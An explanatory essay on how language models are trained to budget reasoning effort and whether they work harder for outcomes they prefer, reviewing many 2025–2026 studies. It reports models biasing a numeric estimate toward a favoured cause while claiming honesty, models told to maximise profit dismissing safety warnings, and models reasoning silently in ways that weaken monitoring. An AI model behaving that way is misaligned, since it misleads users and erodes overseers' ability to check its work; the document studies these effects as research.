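This objection is correct about the experiments in which pay helps. American pupils answered more questions to keep their dollars, so people can reason for an unfamiliar purpose when it serves a goal they already have. That doesn't show that they would reason as well if all their goals were replaced. Language models raise a similar problem, because a goal in a prompt is added to the tendencies training has already produced, and offering a model a reward may not change those tendencies.

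But the objection doesn't explain the experiments in which pay fails to improve people's reasoning. The Nairobi students wanted money before they came to the laboratory, so the bonus didn't depend on giving them a new goal. If people automatically used their full reasoning ability for their own goals, the students should have done so for the bonus.

To study replacement, researchers would need people who come to want something for its own sake. They could pay a large group to check shipping records for a year, then stop the pay and see whether anyone kept checking for pleasure. They could then measure whether the people who had acquired this interest did as well without pay as they had with it. Since these people would also have had a year's practice, the fairest comparison would be with people who had learned just as much about shipping but were glad to stop.

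## How language models learn how long to reason

Experimenters can offer the birdwatcher more money, but they can't change how unpleasant she finds it to concentrate. The developers of a language model have more control, because they can decide during training how much long reasoning lowers the model's score. Anyone can then measure how this penalty affects the model's reasoning.

Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the tokens in this working are called *reasoning tokens*. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, models became much better at hard problems once they had room to break the problems into parts. Developers encourage this with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored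 well more likely.

If the score depends only on the answer, training does little to keep a model's reasoning short. But developers pay for the computing time each token takes, so they often lower the score for longer reasoning.

### A price for each token

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each reasoning token costs c. If p(n) is the probability of a correct answer after n tokens, then

average score = p(n) − cn

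One more token raises the probability of success by about p′(n) and lowers the score by c. The best length is therefore where

p′(n) = c

This is the same trade-off as in the expected value of control model, with the number of tokens in place of the intensity of control. For example, if p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/s), where a larger s means a harder problem, the best length is s × ln(1/(sc)), and the model succeeds with probability 1 − sc. If sc is 1 or more, the best length is zero.

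| Problem | Price of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Price of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (s = 1,000) | 2,303 tokens, 90% correct | 4,605 tokens, 99% correct |
| Hard (s = 5,000) | 3,466 tokens, 50% correct | 14,979 tokens, 95% correct |
| Very hard (s = 20,000) | 0 tokens, 0% correct | 32,189 tokens, 80% correct |

With the larger penalty per token, the model should reason longer on the hard problem than on the easy one, but give up on the very hard one. The person in the earlier worked example did the same when effort became a tenth as effective. Someone who saw only the 0% score might conclude that the model couldn't solve the very hard problem, although it could do so four times out of five if the penalty were smaller.

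The formula describes the lengths that training favours, though real training may not reach them. The model doesn't need to do the calculation itself. The curve can also rise and then fall. Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found that a correct solution is most likely at a certain length and less likely beyond it. That length tended to be greater for problems in which a model had to keep track of more successive changes. Beyond it, p′(n) is negative, so a model should stop even if there is no penalty for using more tokens.

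### An effort setting from 1 to 100

The Chinese company DeepSeek put a price of this kind into a model it released in September 2026. As its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains, each training problem came with an instruction that stated an effort level b, on a scale from 1 to 100. The penalty for an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens was

penalty = k(b) × ℓ/L

where L is a fixed reference length. A single token therefore cost k(b)/L, which takes the place of c. The price fell as the effort level rose:

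k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the value of k at that level, and τ sets how quickly k falls as b rises. Raising b by τ cuts k by 63%. Training compared each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level, so a short answer at low effort was never compared with a long one at high effort.

DeepSeek chose an exponential price because it makes the setting fairly easy to predict. Suppose the benefit of another token also falls exponentially, so that p′(ℓ) = a × e^(−ℓ/s). Setting this equal to k(b)/L gives

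best length = s × ln(aL/k₀) + (s/τ)(b − b_min)

Each extra point of effort then adds the same number of tokens, s/τ, and adds more of them on problems where s is larger.

Halving the penalty for each token has the same effect on the length of a model's reasoning as doubling the score for a correct answer. As with Ann and Ben, an observer who knew only the lengths couldn't tell which the developer had done. We know how DeepSeek rewarded its model only because the company published its method.

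DeepSeek tested the setting on eight sets of reasoning problems. Raising it from 25 to 100 made the average answer 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school pupils, answers grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400, and at 100 the model solved every problem. On the much harder MathArena Apex 2025, answers grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 66%. On a set of science questions that the model already answered well, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

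Token counts rose most on the hardest problems, as the formula predicts, but the formula is only an approximation. DeepSeek notes that the instruction may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons. On programming tasks that took many steps, a higher setting always produced more text, but accuracy rose unevenly and sometimes dipped. The penalty also has a maximum. Once an answer is long enough to reach it, more tokens add no further penalty, so there is no incentive for the model to stop while they still improve its chances of being right.

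### Choosing how long to reason before starting

With DeepSeek's model, the user or the developer picks the effort level. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to pick the level itself. The first token of each answer had to be NoThink, Short or Long. A correct answer started with a reward of 1.3 for NoThink, 1.2 for Short and 1.0 for Long. The NoThink and Short rewards shrank by 0.016% and 0.006% with each token, while the Long reward stayed the same. NoThink therefore gave the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those between 800 and 3,000, and Long for anything longer.

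Models trained like this tend to settle on one choice for everything, because a choice that does slightly better gets used more and so reinforced more. This happened in an earlier version with two choices. Its number puzzles had solutions of about 300 tokens whether easy or hard, so there was nothing to gain from choosing well. For the three-way version, Kassenaar and colleagues switched to competition mathematics, which varies more in difficulty. They also marked NoThink and Short answers wrong if they ran past a limit, and nudged the model towards using all three choices.

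The nudge partly explains why all three remained in use, but it didn't specify which problems to treat as easy. The model mostly used NoThink on the easiest of five difficulty levels and Long on the hardest, although its training didn't include those levels. On MATH-500, a set of 500 new problems from the same source, the average response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. The researchers also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on two years of AIME problems.

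| Problems | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easiest) | 83.1% | 78.1% | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 41% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hardest) | 24.8% | 24.9% | 13% |

The paper describes accuracy as staying within one or two points of the original model, but on GSM8K it fell by five points. The model seems to have reasoned too briefly on some of the easy problems. Choosing how long to reason was still better than always being brief, since a version trained to use only Short scored 75.6% on GSM8K with answers of almost the same length.

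Before it starts working on a problem, the model chooses how long to reason, so it has to judge the problem by how it looks. Lieder and colleagues proposed that people learn the value of cognitive control in much the same way, from features of a situation that have accompanied success in the past. The small model's habits carried over to new sets of problems, but these were all in mathematics.

The form of the length penalty also affects when a model should give up. DeepSeek's penalty applies to every answer, whereas Kassenaar and colleagues reduced the reward only for correct ones, so length made no difference to the score of a wrong answer. For the very hard problem in the first table, the best length is zero if each token subtracts 0.0001 from the score, but about 8,100 tokens if each token removes 0.01% of the reward for success. DeepSeek's penalty is closer to the human case, because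 the birdwatcher's effort is unpleasant whether or not she finds the container.

### Token counts and human response times

In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues compared how much effort people and models put into the same problems, which were of seven kinds. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on puzzles in which they had to work out how one grid of colours had turned into another.

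*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main results for the model DeepSeek-R1. Within each kind of problem, token counts and response times had an average correlation of 0.57, so one accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the other. When de Varda's team compared the averages for the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, though with only seven data points the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.8.

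In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues doubted that the tokens reflected effort at all. When they made gpt-oss-120b write more reasoning, less, or none on six of the seven kinds of problem, its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as one-digit numbers, although people take longer over the two-digit ones. They suggested that models had seen harder problems paired with longer solutions in training and were reproducing the pattern.

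De Varda's team replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy and follows the main sources of difficulty in a problem. Hu and Wang's results mostly support the second claim. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as whether the sum required carrying a digit, using two models and sums written in both numerals and words. The harder sums got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence, because the 48 are the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, and the settings barely changed the lengths. For the larger model, as for people, carrying made a clear difference when the sums were in numerals.

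Some evidence also suggests that models don't merely copy the lengths of solutions they have seen. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu and others of models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. The original models, which had learned by reinforcement, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the imitators. If copying produced the match, the imitators should have matched human response times at least as well as the originals, unless the two groups differed in some other relevant way.

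Vankov and colleagues' main result is harder to answer. If a model is just as accurate without its reasoning, then p(n) is nearly flat, and even a small penalty on length should have trained it to write almost nothing. Much of the text therefore seems to be wasted. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes another study with similar results, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' reasoning had very little effect on their answers to maths questions. Wasted tokens are a poor measure of how much work a problem required, but they can still show which problems are harder, much as a nervous student might write more on every question but most on the difficult ones.

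Two other critics, Yueqing Hu and Marin Dujmović, questioned what the match means. Hu argued that the written reasoning may not describe the computation that produces the answer. De Varda's team replied that it doesn't have to, as long as its length tracks how much computation the problem takes. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work quite differently, and compared them to a bird and a car. De Varda's team accepted that they had not shown a shared mechanism. That leaves the more modest claim that people and models both put more effort into problems that need more. We would expect this of any system that learns to weigh gain against effort.

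### Problems that don't look hard

A model might still recognise a hard type of problem from its form and write more even when it doesn't need to. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to prevent this by using questions about short everyday stories, because the form of such questions shows little about how hard they are. Participants read the beginning and end of a story and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. In one story, a man works at a renaissance fair, and at the end people have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

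Arthur tested 120 people and seven reasoning models on 160 of these stories. Longer stories took people longer to read, so he removed the effect of length. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, all statistically significant. People also tended to fail on the same stories as the models. They were correct 82.5% of the time on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, compared with 47.8% on the ones it got wrong.

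But DeepSeek-V3, a language model with no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. The difference between it and DeepSeek-R1, which is based on it, could easily be due to chance. So, at least on these stories, a model may be able to write more about the cases that people find difficult without learning how long to reason.

### Changing the setting while comparing with people

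Hu and Wang tested whether the match between models' reasoning length and human response times depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. The correlation across the six kinds was 0.89 at every setting, and the average match within each kind barely changed. They concluded that the models learn in training how to divide their reasoning among problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

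The evidence for this is weak because the effort setting had so little effect. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged match means little if the lengths didn't change either. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" by about 2.4 to 1, short of the usual threshold of 3 to 1. Even a setting that worked perfectly might have left the match unchanged, since doubling the length of every answer doesn't change a correlation.

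In some models, the effort setting is more than a limit. DeepSeek's setting at least doubled the average answer length on all eight of its problem sets. Arthur found that high effort raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 54% to 69% on the one-third of his stories that people found hardest. The correlation with people's response times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, and the difference was not significant. This is better evidence that the match can persist when effort changes, because here the setting affected the model's accuracy.

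### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

All these comparisons count only the reasoning a model writes down, and models can increasingly reason without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

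People take time to solve problems in their heads, so response times capture some of their silent work, but a token count of zero would make GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute problem look as if it took no work. Penalising written tokens during training could even encourage silent reasoning, because it would favour a model that reached the same answer with less text. The institute's figures don't show whether this has happened.

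### Who sets the price

Whatever makes the birdwatcher reluctant to exert effort comes from within her, but the developer sets the penalty for each token a model uses. That penalty reflects the developer's computing bill and users' patience, and need not be related to any other goals the model may have. If DeepSeek had halved k₀, the finished model would probably have reasoned for longer at every setting without caring more about the answers.

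This makes models useful for checking the mathematics of effort, since nobody can halve a person's dislike of thinking and see what happens. They are less useful for testing whether reasoning works equally well for every goal. In these studies, a correct answer counted the same whatever the problem was about, and so did a token. The researchers varied the difficulty of the problems but not the model's stake in them. If one of these models wrote more on problems about warblers than on problems about containers, the most likely explanation would be that the warbler problems were harder for it.

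## Experiments on whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer

Suppose the birdwatcher enters an essay competition about bike lanes, and the sponsor promises to protect her marsh if she wins. The task would be the same if the prize were a new car park, but we would expect her to try harder for the marsh. Researchers have set up similar competitions for language models. They first find out which outcomes a model prefers, meaning those it consistently chooses over others. Then they keep the task the same and change only what will happen if the model does well.

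### An essay competition for giant pandas

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model made thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, such as a number of people from one country or animals of one species, and the rest were government policies. Zhou and Ackerman used the choices to give every outcome a score, or *utility*, for each model. The scores correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside to test them, so the models' preferences were consistent.

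The models then wrote essays, summarized grant proposals, reported on technical failures and translated from Chinese, with each task part of a competition. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, a model had to argue that cities should expand bike lanes at the expense of street parking. If its essay won, a sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas.

Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing which outcome each piece was for. They saw each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders, and the majority decided.

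Finding no difference would mean little if the models couldn't do better work or the judges couldn't recognize it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons. In the first, both prompts said success would pay for care at a children's hospital, but one ended with an appeal to try as hard as possible. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt said success would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, and the other named no cause. The researchers excluded any refusals.

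| Work the judges compared | Wins for the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' work, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28. The models therefore had unused capacity, as the goal-directedness measure defines it, but even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't lead them to use it.

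Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes were too similar to affect the models' work. Models did not reliably do better work for the preferred outcome when the gap in utility was larger. The preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gap, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for favoured ones. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

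This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a small one. The judges declared more than half of the pairs a tie, and the percentages exclude those pairs. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so we don't know how much better people's essays would be if they were writing for a cause they favoured. It might not help much, since offering the students in Nairobi a month's income did not improve their results on the abstract card task.

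A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was invented. The reply was that harmful causes had affected the models' work in the same kind of competition, and that their written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. The first point is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, and a model might react to the word even if it thought the competition was fictional.

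### Questions that raise money for a cause

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had already run a similar test using questions with right answers. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would raise money for one of the recipients.

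Two of the models did slightly better when the money would go to recipients they preferred. One answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman could have missed an effect this small in their experiment.

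The same preferences strongly affected what the models recommended. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, all five models tended to favour the one they had ranked higher. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low.

On longer tasks, in which models searched the web or solved hacking puzzles, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect of the recipient. However, they used only ten recipients and ran each task five times per recipient, so they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may make them work well for the user regardless of who else benefits.

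### Motivation that models report

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. A language model then judged the quality of the work. Models did better on tasks they said they were more motivated to do. The average correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were already old when the paper came out.

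The ratings are hard to interpret because they came from different tasks. Models reported high motivation to explain computer code and low motivation to count from one to a billion. The kind of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. A model can't count to a billion in a single answer, so it would do badly at that task however motivated it was. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* similarly suggests that a motivation rating may instead be a prediction of how well the model will do.

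Nahum and colleagues also varied motivation by adding a sentence or two before the same task. Telling the models that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard" reduced the judged effort and quality of all five models' work, as did telling them that the task was meaningless. Promising them $1,000 increased the motivation they reported but had mixed effects on quality. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money had a larger effect than the promise of gaining it.

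These comparisons avoid the problem of different tasks, but telling a model that there is no point in trying is close to instructing it not to try. A model that followed the hint would do worse whether or not it was motivated to lose. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal to try hard has the same problem, because a model could follow it without preferring any outcome. Both results show that models can adjust their effort when a prompt suggests it, but not that they do so to get an outcome they prefer.

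### A payment that never goes through

Persistence is another measure of effort. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool returned an error every time, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay an animal charity, waiting longer before each new attempt, and then asked the user what to do.

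Betley and colleagues ran the task 50 times for each recipient and separately asked the models how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. All three models tended to try more often for recipients they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only the result for Claude is fairly clear.

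The recipient also affects whether a payment seems appropriate. GPT-5.5 refused 47 of 50 payments to the Trump campaign and 47 of 50 to a Democratic campaign fund. The researchers left out refusals, so the average for each of these two recipients came from only three runs. A model that nearly refused might also give up early because of doubts about political payments in general, whichever party it preferred.

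Two of the models tried most often when they could choose the recipient themselves. In 68% of these runs, Gemini was still going when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns and about 149 attempts. This was very persistent but not very competent, because no number of attempts could have succeeded. Claude stopped and asked the user, which was probably more useful.

### Choosing the shorter task

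In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and then do the version they picked. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms.

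Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the tedious and creative answers were about the same length. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reasoned before answering, this difference correlated 0.83 with a general measure of capability. Among the nine that didn't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

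Wang and colleagues argue that this can't just be a habit of keeping answers short, which training on length might produce, because the models were more willing to write long creative answers. Another possible explanation is that the models were avoiding mistakes, since each extra temperature they gave could be wrong, while a metaphor has no single right answer.

The experiment also doesn't show how well models do work they would rather avoid. A model might choose to convert 40 temperatures instead of 80, but convert all 80 perfectly if a user asked it to. The human experiments had the same limitation. Older adults wanted more money to do a hard memory task, but they might have worked just as hard as anyone else after accepting it.

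*Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of choice but varies whether a task benefits the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. Such choices could help test Slama and colleagues' suggestion. If helping the user already matters most to a model, 60 pandas may add little to its motivation.

### Conclusions that suit a goal

A preference could also affect which conclusion a model reaches, as in human motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinions. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position on an energy law. No model closely reproduced the pattern of human answers in any of the four experiments.

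This isn't strong evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. Only three of the ten models answered enough questions to be included in the comparison for all four experiments. A model also has no party membership that could bias its reasoning unless someone assigns it one. Pate and colleagues gave some models personal characteristics in one experiment and found no human-like pattern, but they cite earlier studies in which assigned identities did bias models' reasoning.

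Giving a model a goal can have a clearer effect. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models review ambiguous warnings for an invented company. In one case, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but an employee gave a reassuring explanation. Telling the models to maximise profit made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss such warnings. The share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74% to 61%. The models mentioned the risk in over 99% of cases with or without the instruction, so they hadn't overlooked it.

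So attributes this to motivated reasoning aimed at profit. But in a follow-up experiment, telling models to use sound business judgment had almost as large an effect as telling them to maximise profit, while telling them to prioritise safety had almost none. The models may have been imitating a typical manager. Three of the original eight models were hardly affected. In any case, the goal came from the prompt, much as the green cab company's lawyer got a goal from a client.

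Betley and colleagues found a bias that is harder to explain this way. In their main experiments, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. In one version, an estimate above a certain number would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. In the other version, the causes were swapped. Most of the models gave estimates that leaned towards whichever side helped the good cause.

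In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. It first calculated 54 million, then kept lowering the number of spots per giraffe until the total reached 36 million, while repeatedly saying that its estimate was honest. Somewhat similarly, people who thought their saliva test result was bad news waited longer and tested themselves again.

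### Following a cue or pursuing an outcome

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of writing, Betley and colleagues measured persistence and bias, and Wang and colleagues measured choices. A preference that appears in one setting may not appear in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questions about their preferences with their choices in strategic games. The answers suggested more concern for a partner's payoff and the environment than the choices did.

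The outcomes also differed in how strongly a model might value them. A ranking shows which outcomes a model consistently chooses, but not how much it values each one. Saving pandas and saving people are both good, even if a model always chooses the people. Developers specifically train models to avoid funding bioweapons, and that outcome had a clear effect on quality.

The giraffe experiment is the best evidence that an outcome itself can influence a model. Both versions mentioned a good cause, a bad cause and a threshold, so a model that only reacted to those words should have given similar estimates. But the estimates depended on which answer would help the good cause. The models may still have been trying to please the user. In one run, a Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the money to go to the good cause.

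A preference may also change a model's answers more easily than it improves the model's work. Claude could help the good cause by settling on a convenient number, but helping the pandas would have required writing a better essay.

Researchers could apply the same reversal to effort by telling a model that a sponsor will fund bioweapons *unless* its essay wins. If the model's work got worse because bioweapons were mentioned, it should get worse again. If the model was trying to prevent the outcome, it should now write a better essay than it would with no cause at stake. The experiment should include the most capable models, because at least one preference, avoiding tedious work, seems to get stronger as models improve. Zhou and Ackerman left those models out because of the cost.
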